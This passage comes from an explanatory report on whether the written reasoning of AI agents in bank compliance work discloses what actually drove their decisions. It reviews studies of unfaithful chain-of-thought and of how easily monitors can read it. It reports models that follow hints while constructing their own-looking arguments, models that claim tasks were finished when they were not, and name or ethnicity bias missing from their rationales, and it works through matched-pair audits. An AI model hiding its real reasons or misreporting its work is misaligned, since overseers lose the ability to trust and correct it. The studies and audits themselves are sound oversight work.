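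The difficulty of a hint also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues compared how well each model decoded a hint with and without a trace. Most of the models needed a trace for multi-digit multiplication, but Claude Opus 4.8 barely benefited from one. Models usually wrote out the steps for such hints even when they could have decoded them without a trace. The rate at which models followed a hint without disclosing it did not exceed 30% for any combination of model and hint family. The researchers suspect that training has made writing out the steps a habit, and they warn that further training could remove it.

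The same study also tracked one model, OLMo-3, through its training. After learning from worked examples, the model followed simple hints most often but also disclosed this most openly. Its reasoning often derived the right answer, pointed out the conflict with the hint, and then stated that it was switching to the hinted answer. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between pairs of responses, the model followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own. These results cover one model family and one set of questions, but they fit the worry that a vendor who trains an agent on the notes reviewers prefer may get better arguments and less disclosure.

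### What a monitor can detect

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, examines whether a second model, the monitor, can read a trace and correctly answer a specific question about the first model's behaviour, such as whether a hint influenced it. It sets aside whether the trace is completely faithful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains this choice with an example. A model doing long multiplication may not write that 2 × 2 = 4, so its trace is strictly incomplete, but anyone who knows the times table can follow it.

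Their score multiplies two rates: the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.25 and a perfect one gets 1. Hint tests need an extra step, because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. If the model gives the hinted answer with probability p₁ when the hint is present and p₀ when it is absent, then at least this share of the hinted answers must be due to the hint:

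(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

In the earlier Northstar example, the agent closed the alert in 90 of 100 runs with the old closure record in the file and in 40 of 100 without it. The formula gives (0.9 − 0.4) / 0.9, or about 56%, so at least 50 of the 90 closures depended on that record. A monitor reading those 90 traces should detect the record's influence in at least 50 of them to get full marks on that part of the score.

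Small apparent effects can be noise. Guan and colleagues first kept every question on which the hint seemed to have some effect. In one of their tests, noise then caused most of an apparent decline in how easily a model could be monitored as its training went on. They now use part of the runs to decide whether the hint had an effect and the rest to calculate the score.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used a suite of 13 evaluations and reports that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Monitors did much better with the trace than with only the model's actions and final answers. Traces also became more informative when researchers let a model reason for longer. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding about long traces, because Anthropic compared acknowledging and non-acknowledging traces without changing how long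 the model could think.

The monitors did poorly on Scruples, which tests whether a model sides with the user when judging who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. In another test, tools failed or essential information was missing, and the monitors missed some cases where the model claimed to have finished the task anyway. Guan and colleagues point out that such a lie takes little reasoning. The same would be true for an agent that reports a news search it never completed.

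These scores probably overstate how well an examiner would do with the same text. The monitor is told what the hint is and asked whether it mattered. An examiner who opens the Northstar log doesn't know whether to look for the old closure, the owner's name or something else.

### A newer model with less informative traces

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did worse on these tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter traces that often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs, and reports that Astra more often produced empty or nearly empty traces. OpenAI writes that the model seems to have less need, and less tendency, to put its reasoning into words. If so, the argument from necessity applies to fewer tasks as models become more capable.

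Two of the tests, both versions of Health Queries, resemble alert review more closely than exam questions do. The model reads a patient's symptoms and a case file with sections such as laboratory results and medical history, then predicts the diagnosis. One version removes a section from the file and later restores it, to see whether the trace shows that the section mattered. The other adds the patient's opinion of what is wrong.

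Astra's disadvantage largely disappeared when researchers compared longer traces of similar length, if the change was a missing section of evidence. It remained if the change involved the patient's opinion. The opinion changed how often Astra gave particular answers, but its traces contained what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". However, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did.

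This is one developer's report on one model family, and OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol itself as the monitor. But the contrast is relevant to Northstar, where the invoice is evidence and the old closure is someone's opinion about the case. A trace might reliably show whether the invoice affected the decision but not whether the old closure did.

### How far the results carry over to alerts

Much of alert review resembles the simple hint experiments. In a sanctions case, the agent may only have to decide whether a customer and a listed person are the same, choosing from a short list of dispositions. The file often contains a suggested answer, such as a risk rating or an earlier analyst's "false positive", which the agent can adopt without any calculation. Young's consistency hint, which had low acknowledgement rates, is the closest equivalent. However, it referred to the model's own supposed answer,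 while an old disposition usually comes from someone else.

Most of the experiments plant wrong answers, often in suspicious places. In bank work, an earlier disposition belongs in the file and is usually right, so an agent might cite it more readily. The little evidence on helpful cues suggests the opposite. Young describes a 2025 study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The Health Queries test also used a helpful cue, an opinion that gave the correct diagnosis. If agents behave this way with alerts, they will rarely mention earlier dispositions that are right, and a bank may not notice how much its agent relies on them until one is wrong.

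Other alerts are more like the harder tasks. An agent that follows money through several accounts over three months, or works out who owns a chain of companies, has to collect records, track amounts and combine them, so its trace should contain much of the working. Adding Northstar's three deposits is probably too easy to belong in this group. If Claude Opus 4.8 hardly needs a trace to multiply multi-digit numbers, a model of that strength can probably add $9,200, $9,500 and $9,800 without one.

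An agent might trace every payment correctly and log each step, but then close the case because an analyst closed the previous one, and leave that reason out of the log. None of these experiments combined a long investigation with a suggestive label such as the analyst's earlier decision, so they don't show how often this would happen. A bank can't infer from a detailed account of the evidence that the final step is equally well documented.

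Many models let the customer set how much reasoning they do, which gives banks some control over how easily they can monitor an agent. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could match a larger one on ability and be easier to monitor, though it used more compute. A bank with thousands of routine false positives to close would save money by keeping reasoning short. But these are also the alerts where the agent can most easily copy an old label without working through the case, so the bank would be shortening the traces that are already least informative.

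## Influence of a customer's name, nationality or ethnicity that the log omits

The name of Northstar's owner may have influenced the agent's decision without appearing in the case note. Names are harder to audit than invoices because a bank has to use them for some purposes and must not use them for others. Most of the evidence in this section comes from tests of mortgage, loan and hiring decisions, many of them on synthetic data. Only one experiment gave language models compliance alerts to decide, and its customers were also synthetic.

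### When a place or a name is proper evidence

Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to treat customers differently according to risk. DNB, the Dutch central bank, describes this as the core of the Dutch act, under which banks must monitor higher-risk customers more strictly and turn away those whose risk is excessive. Banks may therefore lawfully look more closely at a customer because of a payment to a country that the European Commission classes as high-risk. The European legislation behind the act also requires banks to respect fundamental rights.

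In sanctions screening, the customer's name is evidence. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested three open-weight models on synthetic customers screened against the real UK and EU sanctions lists. Under the study's written policy, a model could clear an alert only if the customer's date of birth conflicted with every listed date, or if the name was different and not just another spelling of the listed one. A difference in nationality alone was not enough. If an agent following that policy writes "spelling variant of the listed name, date of birth agrees", it has given a proper reason to escalate.

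It is different if an agent treats a name as a sign that a customer is foreign or a risk. The surname of Northstar's owner is not evidence of where the cash came from, although the wire to the United Kingdom does show where money went.

Customers' names influenced banks' checks before banks used language-model agents. According to NL Times' *Customers sue ING Bank, allege racial profiling in anti-terror screening*, Jalal Et-Talabi moved €100 from his own credit card to his own account in 2022 and typed "100 euros cash Abdelhamid", his brother's name, in the description. A week later ING asked him to cooperate with a customer investigation, and he says it mainly asked who Abdelhamid was. DutchNews.nl's *ING carried out extra checks on clients with foreign names* (2024) reports that the Dutch human rights institute ruled in July 2024 that ING had discriminated against him and one other customer.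 Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Disproportionate checks for people with foreign names* describes this kind of discrimination as indirect and traces it to the sanctions rules, which can burden people with non-Dutch names more than others even when a bank searches the lists lawfully.

ING's question at least revealed what had caught the bank's attention, which an agent's note might not do. Suppose a bank runs two copies of the Northstar file that differ only in the owner's name, and the agent escalates only the copy with an Arabic name. Its note reads, "Rapid movement of cash to an overseas supplier, source of funds unclear." The note is true, and a bank may lawfully consider an overseas payment. But the same payment is in both copies, so it can't explain why the agent escalated one and closed the other. An examiner who sees only the escalated copy has no reason to doubt the note.

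A plausible reason can also keep people from questioning a decision. In another Dutch case, ASN Bank sent back a payment that a customer had made to his sister in Gaza and never told him why. DutchNews.nl's *Bank discriminated against client by refusing Gaza payment* (2024) reports that the rights institute suspected racial discrimination because the bank gave no explanation. If the bank had given a plausible reason, even a false one, the institute might not have had that ground for suspicion.

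Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, split the influence of a customer's country in two. They studied conventional classifiers, not language models, on synthetic transactions. The country can matter indirectly, because people in different countries use their accounts differently, and directly, if the classifier treats two customers differently although they behave alike:

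total effect = direct effect + indirect effect.

Multerer and colleagues calculate the direct effect by changing only the country label and keeping the behaviour they would expect in a reference country. The classifier whose detection score rose most with country data, from 0.20 to 0.42 out of 1, also had the largest direct effects. They typically regard a direct effect as unfair. That would be too strict for a country on an official high-risk list, but no country in their data was on one. A direct effect of a customer's name seems hard to justify, except in list matching.

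### Deposits from people with non-English names

Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MortarBench*, tested how language models read names on bank statements. Their benchmark covers mortgage lending, where an agent checks an applicant's bank statements. The statements are synthetic but match the statistics of 300 real ones. The researchers inserted a deposit labelled "ACH CREDIT" (ACH is a US network for bank transfers) followed by a person's name, then asked, "Which list of deposits, if any, could be of foreign origin?" They used ten names in each of six languages, built from lists of the most common given names and surnames.

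On average across seven models, the answers included 15.7% of the deposits from English names and 74.0% of those from non-English names. The rate was 92.4% for names in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese script. It fell to 52.9% when the researchers wrote the same names in Latin letters, close to the 46.4% for Spanish and French names. These rates differed widely between models.

| Model | English | Spanish and French | Arabic, Hindi and Chinese script | The same names in Latin letters |
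|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 100% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20% | 75% | 100% | 83% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 40% | 77% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30% | 65% | 100% | 57% |

American bank records rarely show a sender's name in Arabic or Chinese characters, so the last column probably better reflects what a bank would see. Most models still show a wide gap in that column. After transliteration, Chinese names stayed at 77% on average, while Arabic names fell to 43% and Hindi names to 39%. The gap between English and other languages was larger for company names (64.9 points) than for personal names (58.3 points).

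Asking which deposits "could be" foreign encourages a model to include doubtful cases. A foreign deposit is not necessarily suspicious, but an agent may rely on the label in later steps. If one model call marks a deposit as possibly foreign because of the sender's name, a second call may write "unexplained funds of possible foreign origin" in the case note. The note then contains a geographic reason, which a bank may lawfully consider, but no record that it was inferred from the name.

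Toles and colleagues also tested informal value transfer systems such as hawala, in which a broker takes money in one place and a partner pays it out in another. Low-income migrant workers often use these systems, as do some criminal networks. The researchers took six questions unrelated to foreign transactions and inserted a payment that named a US service such as PayPal or Venmo, a mainly foreign one such as Alipay or M-Pesa, or an informal system. Models included payments through foreign services only 2.8 points more often than payments through US ones. Compared with the rate for foreign services, the rate for informal systems was 23.2 points higher in Gemini and about 18 higher in GPT-5.5, but 7.1 lower in Claude. With so few questions, a single changed answer moves a rate by about 14 points, so the differences between models may not mean much. A hawala payment can also be relevant in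 its own right to money-laundering work, and a bank would have to decide when it is before calling such an effect improper.

MortarBench measures influence on the models' answers but not whether their rationales would disclose it. The standard prompt included the instruction "Do not think out loud", and the researchers counted only which deposits each model selected. A model asked to explain its choice might have given the sender's Arabic name as the reason.

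The researchers also tested a correction called CRIT. The model rates each candidate transaction from 1 to 5 according to how many assumptions it must make to include the transaction, and the software keeps only those rated 5. This reduced the gap for personal names from 58.3 to 33.1 points, and to zero in GPT-5.5. CRIT discards uncertain answers, so a model may still rely on names but act on them less often. A bank that wants its agent to flag doubtful cases could not use such a high threshold everywhere.

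### Loan decisions and the reasons models gave

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, compared language models' decisions with their written reasoning. Their software searches for possible biases by itself, in five steps, whereas most bias tests start from a list, such as race and gender.

1. It groups the case files by similarity and shows 30 of them to a language model, which proposes features that might affect the decision.
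2. For each feature, another model writes two versions of a file, one with the feature and one without. A third model rejects features whose versions differ in other ways too, which eliminated 42% of the candidates.
3. The model under test decides both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. The software looks at pairs where the decision changed and asks whether the reasoning cites the feature as a justification. It drops the feature if more than 30% of these pairs do.
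5. A statistical test checks whether the changes mostly go in one direction, with a stricter threshold to allow for the many features tested.

If a feature survives, the researchers call it an unverbalised bias. This is close to an unstated influence as defined earlier, except that the feature may appear in up to 30% of the relevant cases. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

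They applied the method to hiring, university admissions and loans. The loan data were 2,500 synthetic applications, modelled on a public dataset, with financial and personal details. The table gives the change in approval rate, in percentage points, for the main features. "Cited" means the software dropped the feature because the model mentioned it too often. "None" means the software found no significant effect or did not propose the feature for that model.

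| Model | Female applicant | Minority ethnicity or name | Minority religion | Good English | Formal tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +2.1 | cited | cited | +3.5 | +3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | cited | cited | cited | +4.8 | +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.8 | cited | cited | +2.1 | none |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.7 | none | cited | none | none |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.1 | cited | cited | none | none |
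| QwQ-32B | +2.2 | +2.2 | cited | none | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | none | +6.0 | +3.7 | none | none |

All the demographic effects favoured women and minorities. A bank that tested only for harm to minorities would have missed them, and MortarBench's results gave no reason to expect them. The blank cells do not show an absence of bias, because "none" includes features that nobody tested, and a "cited" feature may still have changed decisions. Grok often mentioned an applicant's background but called it irrelevant, so the software dropped features that Grok had not really given as reasons.

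In one pair of loan applications, a 55-year-old janitor in Ohio named Andre Thompson reported an annual income of $156,564 and a credit score of 567. When the application listed him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the income was "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it listed him as African American, the model described the same income as "a strong income level" and approved the loan. A money-laundering investigator should notice a mismatch between job and income, so each rationale would look reasonable on its own. Across the pairs in which ethnicity changed the decision, the reasoning cited it 1.7% of the time.

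To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain features. Their software found 85% of these planted biases and always got the direction right. The smaller effects in the table are less certain. GPT-4.1 favoured women by 1.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to +4.2. That interval may be too wide, because the formula assumes independent samples and these were paired. All seven models date from 2025, so a bank's current model may have different preferences.

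### Hiring decisions and attempts at correction

The clearest evidence of demographic influence that is missing from a model's written reasoning comes from hiring experiments. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender and told them not to discriminate. The instructions worked in a simple set-up. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

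In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed. None of its reasoning on those résumés acknowledged race or gender. Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, but the interview rates differed by 10 to 11 points overall, so chance can't account for all the changes.

Karvonen and Marks then corrected the bias inside four open-weight models. Like Esakkiraja and colleagues, they computed the average difference in activations between two sets of inputs, in this case one for each demographic group, and used it as a direction, u. While the model runs, each activation v becomes

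v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u measures how far v points in that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If v·u is 5 and b is 2, the edit subtracts 3 units along u. Afterwards every candidate has the value 2, whichever group the résumé suggests. This kept the remaining bias below 2.5 points, and it also worked when only the candidate's college hinted at race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

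A bank can apply this edit only if it runs the model itself. The edit might also impair a sanctions agent, which needs to know Arabic or Russian names well enough to recognise two spellings of the same name. None of these studies tested for that.

Simpler remedies have worked less well. In a test with Japanese résumés, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that an instruction in the prompt did not stop models from favouring women, and concluded that a remedy has to deal with the name itself. Deleting names isn't enough either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models on résumés from a Singaporean setting, found that languages still revealed ethnicity and hobbies revealed gender in anonymised résumés. Asking the models for a rationale did not reliably reduce the bias and made it worse in some of them, so a bank can't rely on the case note to keep bias out of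 the decision.

Newer models may be less influenced by names and demographics. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) varied the names and demographic details on résumés and found no significant effect on the average scores or rankings from GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol. They warn that random variation could be hiding a small bias, because both models' results varied noticeably when they scored the same résumé again.

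### A matched-pair audit of 200 alerts

A bank can run this kind of test on its own agent. Suppose it takes 200 closed and escalated alerts, leaves out sanctions cases, and makes two copies of each file. The copies are identical except that one has a customer name common among the bank's majority customers and the other a name associated with a minority. The agent decides all 400 files in random order, with these invented results:

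| | Escalated under second name | Not escalated under second name |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated under first name | 40 | 6 |
| Not escalated under first name | 18 | 136 |

Of 200 alerts, the agent escalates 46 (23%) under the first name and 58 (29%) under the second. The gap is (18 − 6) / 200, or 6 percentage points.

To find out whether chance could produce that gap, the bank can use McNemar's test, the same test that Arcuschin and colleagues used. It ignores the 176 alerts with the same outcome under both names. If names made no difference, the other 24 should split about evenly, because a random change is as likely to go one way as the other. The test statistic is

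(18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 144 / 24 = 6.0.

With only 24 pairs, it is better to calculate the probability exactly, as one would for coin tosses. The chance that 24 tosses of a fair coin split 18 to 6 or more unevenly, in either direction, is

2 × [C(24,0) + C(24,1) + … + C(24,6)] / 2²⁴ = 2 × 190,051 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.02,

where C(24,k) is the number of ways to get k heads. So a split this uneven would occur about once in 44 audits of an agent that ignored names. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 1 to 11 points, which leaves a lot of room between a trivial effect and a serious one.

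The name may not have changed all 24 decisions. Ul Haq and colleagues ran the same résumés seven times and found that GPT-6 Luna departed from its usual verdict in 5.6% of runs. If an agent varied that much, two runs on 200 unchanged files could disagree on as many as 21. The total of 24 is therefore unremarkable, and the evidence that the name had an effect is the 18-to-6 split. The bank could measure how much its own agent varies by running each file a second time under the same name.

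Someone then has to read the 48 notes from these 24 pairs. If none cites the name, the audit has found an unstated influence on the agent's decisions as a whole, but it still can't identify which individual notes are unfaithful. Of the 18 alerts that the agent escalated only under the second name, perhaps 6 are random changes, judging by the 6 it escalated only under the first, and the text of the notes may not distinguish them from the rest.

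### What the audit misses

An audit of 200 pairs can reliably detect only large effects. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that, if the decision changes in a fifth of the pairs, an audit of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 8.9 percentage points. The same chance of detecting a gap of 3.1 points requires 1,600 pairs. Most of the loan effects they found were smaller than that. Testing several groups makes detection harder still. A bank that compares five minority groups with the majority would usually divide the 0.05 significance threshold by five, to 0.01, so a p-value of 0.02 would no longer count as significant.

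The test also measures only the net change in dispositions. It could miss an agent that was harsher on the second name in cash cases and more lenient in wire cases, because the changes would cancel out. It would also miss an agent that reached the same disposition both times but searched the news more often, or asked for more documents, when the name sounded foreign. Et-Talabi's complaint was about an investigation, so the bank should compare the tool logs of each pair as well as the outcomes.

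A name can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as ethnicity (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026, *Before a Human Reads the Name*). *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) found that small models also responded to the age and popularity of first names. If the bank tests only one pair of names, it may be measuring a reaction to an old-fashioned name. It should use many names for each group and match them on age and gender. Even then, the test changes only the customer's name, so payment descriptions, supplier names and the customer's language may still carry the same signal, as "Abdelhamid" did at ING.

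Because the two copies contain the same transactions, the audit estimates a direct effect in the sense used by Multerer and colleagues. It can't show whether the bank's rules flag ordinary behaviour that is more common in one group. Multerer and colleagues give the example of international students, who often have new accounts and foreign transfers for innocent reasons. Official guidance treats a new account combined with non-domestic status as a warning sign.

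Sanctions alerts need a different design. If the bank replaces a customer's name that resembles a listed person's, the resemblance disappears and the agent should close the alert. That change in outcome would be correct but would look like bias in the table. The bank could instead change both the customer's name and the listed name, keeping them about as similar as before. The original and replacement pairs will never match perfectly, because names have more accepted spellings in some languages than in others.

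Huyut's results show why a bank should also check these alerts against the known answer. One model he tested, qwen3.8-flash-next, cleared 24 listed persons it should have escalated. In 17 of those cases, it closed the alert even though its own assessment recorded no conflict in the name or date of birth. A simple rule that compares the assessment with the decision would catch those 17 cases without name swaps.

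A name can also determine whether an alert exists. Huyut's conventional matching software found every listed person under an exact name, but only 69% of those whose Arabic names he had respelled in the Turkish way. A second search, which used a machine-learning model to compare names, raised that to 74%. The remaining 26% never became alerts for the language models to decide, so a bank that audited a sample of alerts would miss them.

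## Influence of earlier dispositions and upstream labels

The surname of Northstar's owner should not affect the disposition, but an agent may have good reason to consider how an analyst handled the company's last alert. It matters how much weight the agent gives the old decision and whether it discloses that weight in the case note. None of the experiments in this section used a bank's real alerts. The closest tested a money-laundering monitoring system on Bitcoin transactions and synthetic bank transfers. The others mostly used refund requests, graded texts, campaign messages, quiz questions and database queries.

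### How earlier judgements reach the agent

In the design by Torres and colleagues, an alert can arrive with a risk score from the model that raised it. The customer file lists earlier alerts and cases, and a case memory supplies past dispositions as examples. If a bank splits the work between agents, the second agent also reads the first agent's recommendation. When a reviewer sends an alert back with a comment, the agent reads that comment on its next attempt.

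Northstar's file might therefore contain a low risk score, the earlier closure, a customer summary reading "no concerns identified", and a first agent's recommendation to close. The score, summary and recommendation could all come from the earlier closure rather than from separate judgements. The risk model may lower a customer's score after a closed alert, the summary may paraphrase the analyst's note, and the first agent may have read both.

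### How much weight a closure deserves

Suppose that 5% of alerts like Northstar's involve real suspicion, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that suspicious customers are half as likely as innocent ones to have an earlier closure on file. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio:

(1/19) × 0.5 = 1/38.

Odds of 1 to 38 are a probability of 1/39, or about 2.6%. The closure is evidence, so an agent that ignored it would overestimate the risk.

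Now suppose the customer summary repeats the closure and the agent counts it as a second, independent finding:

(1/19) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/76.

The probability falls to 1/77, about 1.3%, although nobody has learned anything new. If the bank closed alerts below 2%, it would close this one because of the duplicate.

Two judgements can also overlap in part, as when a second analyst rechecks the file after reading the first one's note. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula for such cases. If k sources have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth

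k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent sources. Two perfect copies (ρ = 1) are worth one source, and two closures with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.33, which would put Northstar's probability at about 2.0%. The formula assumes normally distributed errors of equal variance, so it is only a rough guide for closures.

The ratio of one half is also an assumption. If the old alert concerned a single large wire, its closure is weak evidence about structured cash, and the ratio should be close to 1. If the analyst checked sales receipts for the same kind of deposits, the ratio could be far below one half. The agent is anchoring when it gives the closure more weight than such facts justify.

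A change in the answer doesn't by itself prove anchoring. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a suggested number didn't affect a model's answer when the model could already answer the question, but the model repeated the number almost exactly when the question concerned an invented quantity. According to the paper, this may be rational, because the suggestion was the only information available. Experiments can avoid this ambiguity by using suggestions that are irrelevant, random or wrong.

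### Experiments with numbers and earlier verdicts

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested eleven models on 100 questions. For some questions, they first asked whether the answer was above or below a given number, and for others they mentioned an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight. The share of questions with clear anchoring ranged from 22% in a large reasoning model to about 61% in a very small model. DeepSeek-R1's traces mentioned the anchor more often on the questions where it had an effect. This is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show how many affected answers had traces that omitted the anchor.

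The reasoning models in Huang and colleagues' study anchored least, but Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found no reliable benefit from more reasoning. He gave seven models 30 management decisions designed to trigger six human biases, and only anchoring clearly appeared in its human form. Part of his comparison is better controlled because he switched reasoning on and off within the same Claude and GPT models, whereas Huang and colleagues compared different models. However, only five of his scenarios tested anchoring.

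An earlier verdict is closer to what a compliance agent sees. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note saying that the text was a revision and giving its previous score. These scores were random but always below the pass mark. Seven models gave lower grades when the note was included, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades shifted the most, by 0.7 points.

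Kapetanovic and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 real data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content, with human labels as the standard. Of 222 messages that an older classifier had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 classified 21.6% correctly when it did not see the old label and 11.3% when it did. The researchers also attached a note with a wrong label to another 219 messages. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly without the note, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10.2%) when the note was added. The note also called the item a revision, so the label may not explain the whole effect. They do not report whether the models' rationales mentioned the earlier verdict.

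*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured whether models acknowledged planted anchors, hints and distractions, using 1,500 trials per model. A response counted as acknowledgement only if it named the cue's source or value and flagged it as a problem in the same sentence. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Makes the Decision?* that traces often left out the cue that had changed the answer.

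### Past cases retrieved as examples

An agent that retrieves similar cases sees both their facts and their dispositions. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. They wrote 310 refund, warranty and claim requests under nine public policies and kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in some trial runs and denied in others. They presented each request with three past cases nearly identical to it.

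The middle column of the table gives the percentage-point change in approval rate when the three recorded decisions changed from "deny" to "approve". For the last column, the researchers removed the recorded decisions and replaced cases whose facts called for denial with cases whose facts called for approval.

| Model | Recorded decisions changed to "approve" | Facts changed to favour approval, no decisions shown |
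|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not significant) | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not significant) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not significant) | −27.2 |

The three models with no significant label effect are the larger ones in their families, so old labels may pose less risk to a bank that uses a strong current model. But an average effect can be near zero because changes in opposite directions cancel out. With another set of past cases, "approve" labels raised Opus's approval rate on 11 requests and lowered it on 20. The requests were also close calls for DeepSeek but not necessarily for the other models.

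In one example, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rental runs out after ten minutes. DeepSeek denied the request in all six runs when the similar cases were labeled "deny", and approved it in all six when the same cases were labeled "approve". One sampled reason for approval was that the advertised hot water "does not function (criterion 3)". This reason refers to the policy but not the labels, much as the Northstar note mentions the invoice but not the old closure. Yao and colleagues give only a few such samples and don't report how often they occur.

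The researchers also built a store of 780 cases and let a keyword search choose which ones to show. Flipping every stored decision moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 24.9 points towards the wrong labels. The shift was still 15.6 points when the store contained no near-copies of the request. They detected no such shift in Opus or Sol.

The last column matters for a bank that plans to delete the dispositions from retrieved cases. All seven models approved a request less often when it appeared next to cases with stronger grounds for approval, perhaps because it looked weak in comparison. An agent might likewise treat Northstar's deposits as mild if the search returned three blatant structuring cases, even if those cases had no labels.

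### A risk score in a money-laundering monitor

Chaughule and colleagues studied a system in which a conventional model scores a Bitcoin transaction, one agent gathers evidence, and another finds relevant regulations. A language model acting as judge then gives a verdict and writes a justification. Separately, a fixed rule flags the case if a linked wallet's risk score is 0.90 or higher.

One test of the judge raised each transaction's score from 0.10 to 0.90 and left the evidence identical. On 24 real transactions, all four models followed the score every time. The system's prompt had told them to match their verdict to a risk tier based on the score, so they were partly following instructions. Under a neutral prompt, the higher score raised the share of transactions flagged by 0 to 100 percentage points, depending on the model. The evidence consisted of anonymous numerical features that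 a judge could hardly interpret, so relying on a fairly accurate detector's score was not unreasonable.

The researchers also wrote 28 laundering cases in which the attached scores contradicted the readable facts. Under the system's own prompt, Llama 3.1 8B followed the wrong score in 96% of calls, Qwen2.5 14B in 42% and Llama 3.1 70B in 16%. These are old models, and current ones may do better.

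The judge's verdict often did not change the outcome. Across 120 cases, the wallet rule accounted for about 94% of the system's tendency to flag. Readers cannot tell this from the justification, because the judge writes about regulations and evidence whether or not its verdict affects the outcome. When the researchers replaced the relevant regulations with inapplicable ones, the judges often quoted those, and every quotation passed the automatic citation check because the text was genuine.

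### Judgements passed between agents

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, tested how a message containing one agent's answer affects a second agent that has enough evidence to decide for itself. They used five models as receivers and five sets of questions and database tasks. Of the 2,667 items that receivers could solve alone, they got 297 (11.1%) wrong after seeing the message, and the error rate reached 32% for the worst combination of model and task. In 77 of 82 such errors examined, the receiver had adopted the first agent's wrong answer. Describing the message as "unverified tool output" made no clear difference.

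In nearly all of 60 traces from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, the receiving model cited relevant passages but still gave the other agent's wrong answer. For example, DeepSeek was asked when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa, and the evidence listed wins in 2005 and 2010. It answered correctly on its own, but after receiving another agent's answer of 2005, it quoted only the 2005 match in its trace.

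A compliance agent could do the same by accurately citing only the records that support the first agent's recommendation. Some traces disclose the teammate's influence more openly. In one, the model writes that the teammate "oddly picks" an answer, but it gives the same answer "for consistency". Gong and colleagues print six shortened traces, and only two mention the teammate.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports a similar weakness in agents that evaluate other systems' work. A false claim from an earlier screening could change their verdicts even when the agents could inspect the evidence.

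### When one closure looks like several

Suppose an analyst closes an alert on Northstar in January. In May, an agent closes a new alert because of the January decision, and that closure also enters the file. After five closures, an examiner sees a long and consistent history. If the later decisions only copied the first, the probability of real suspicion is still 2.6%, all else being equal. An agent that treated all five closures as independent would estimate it at 0.16%.

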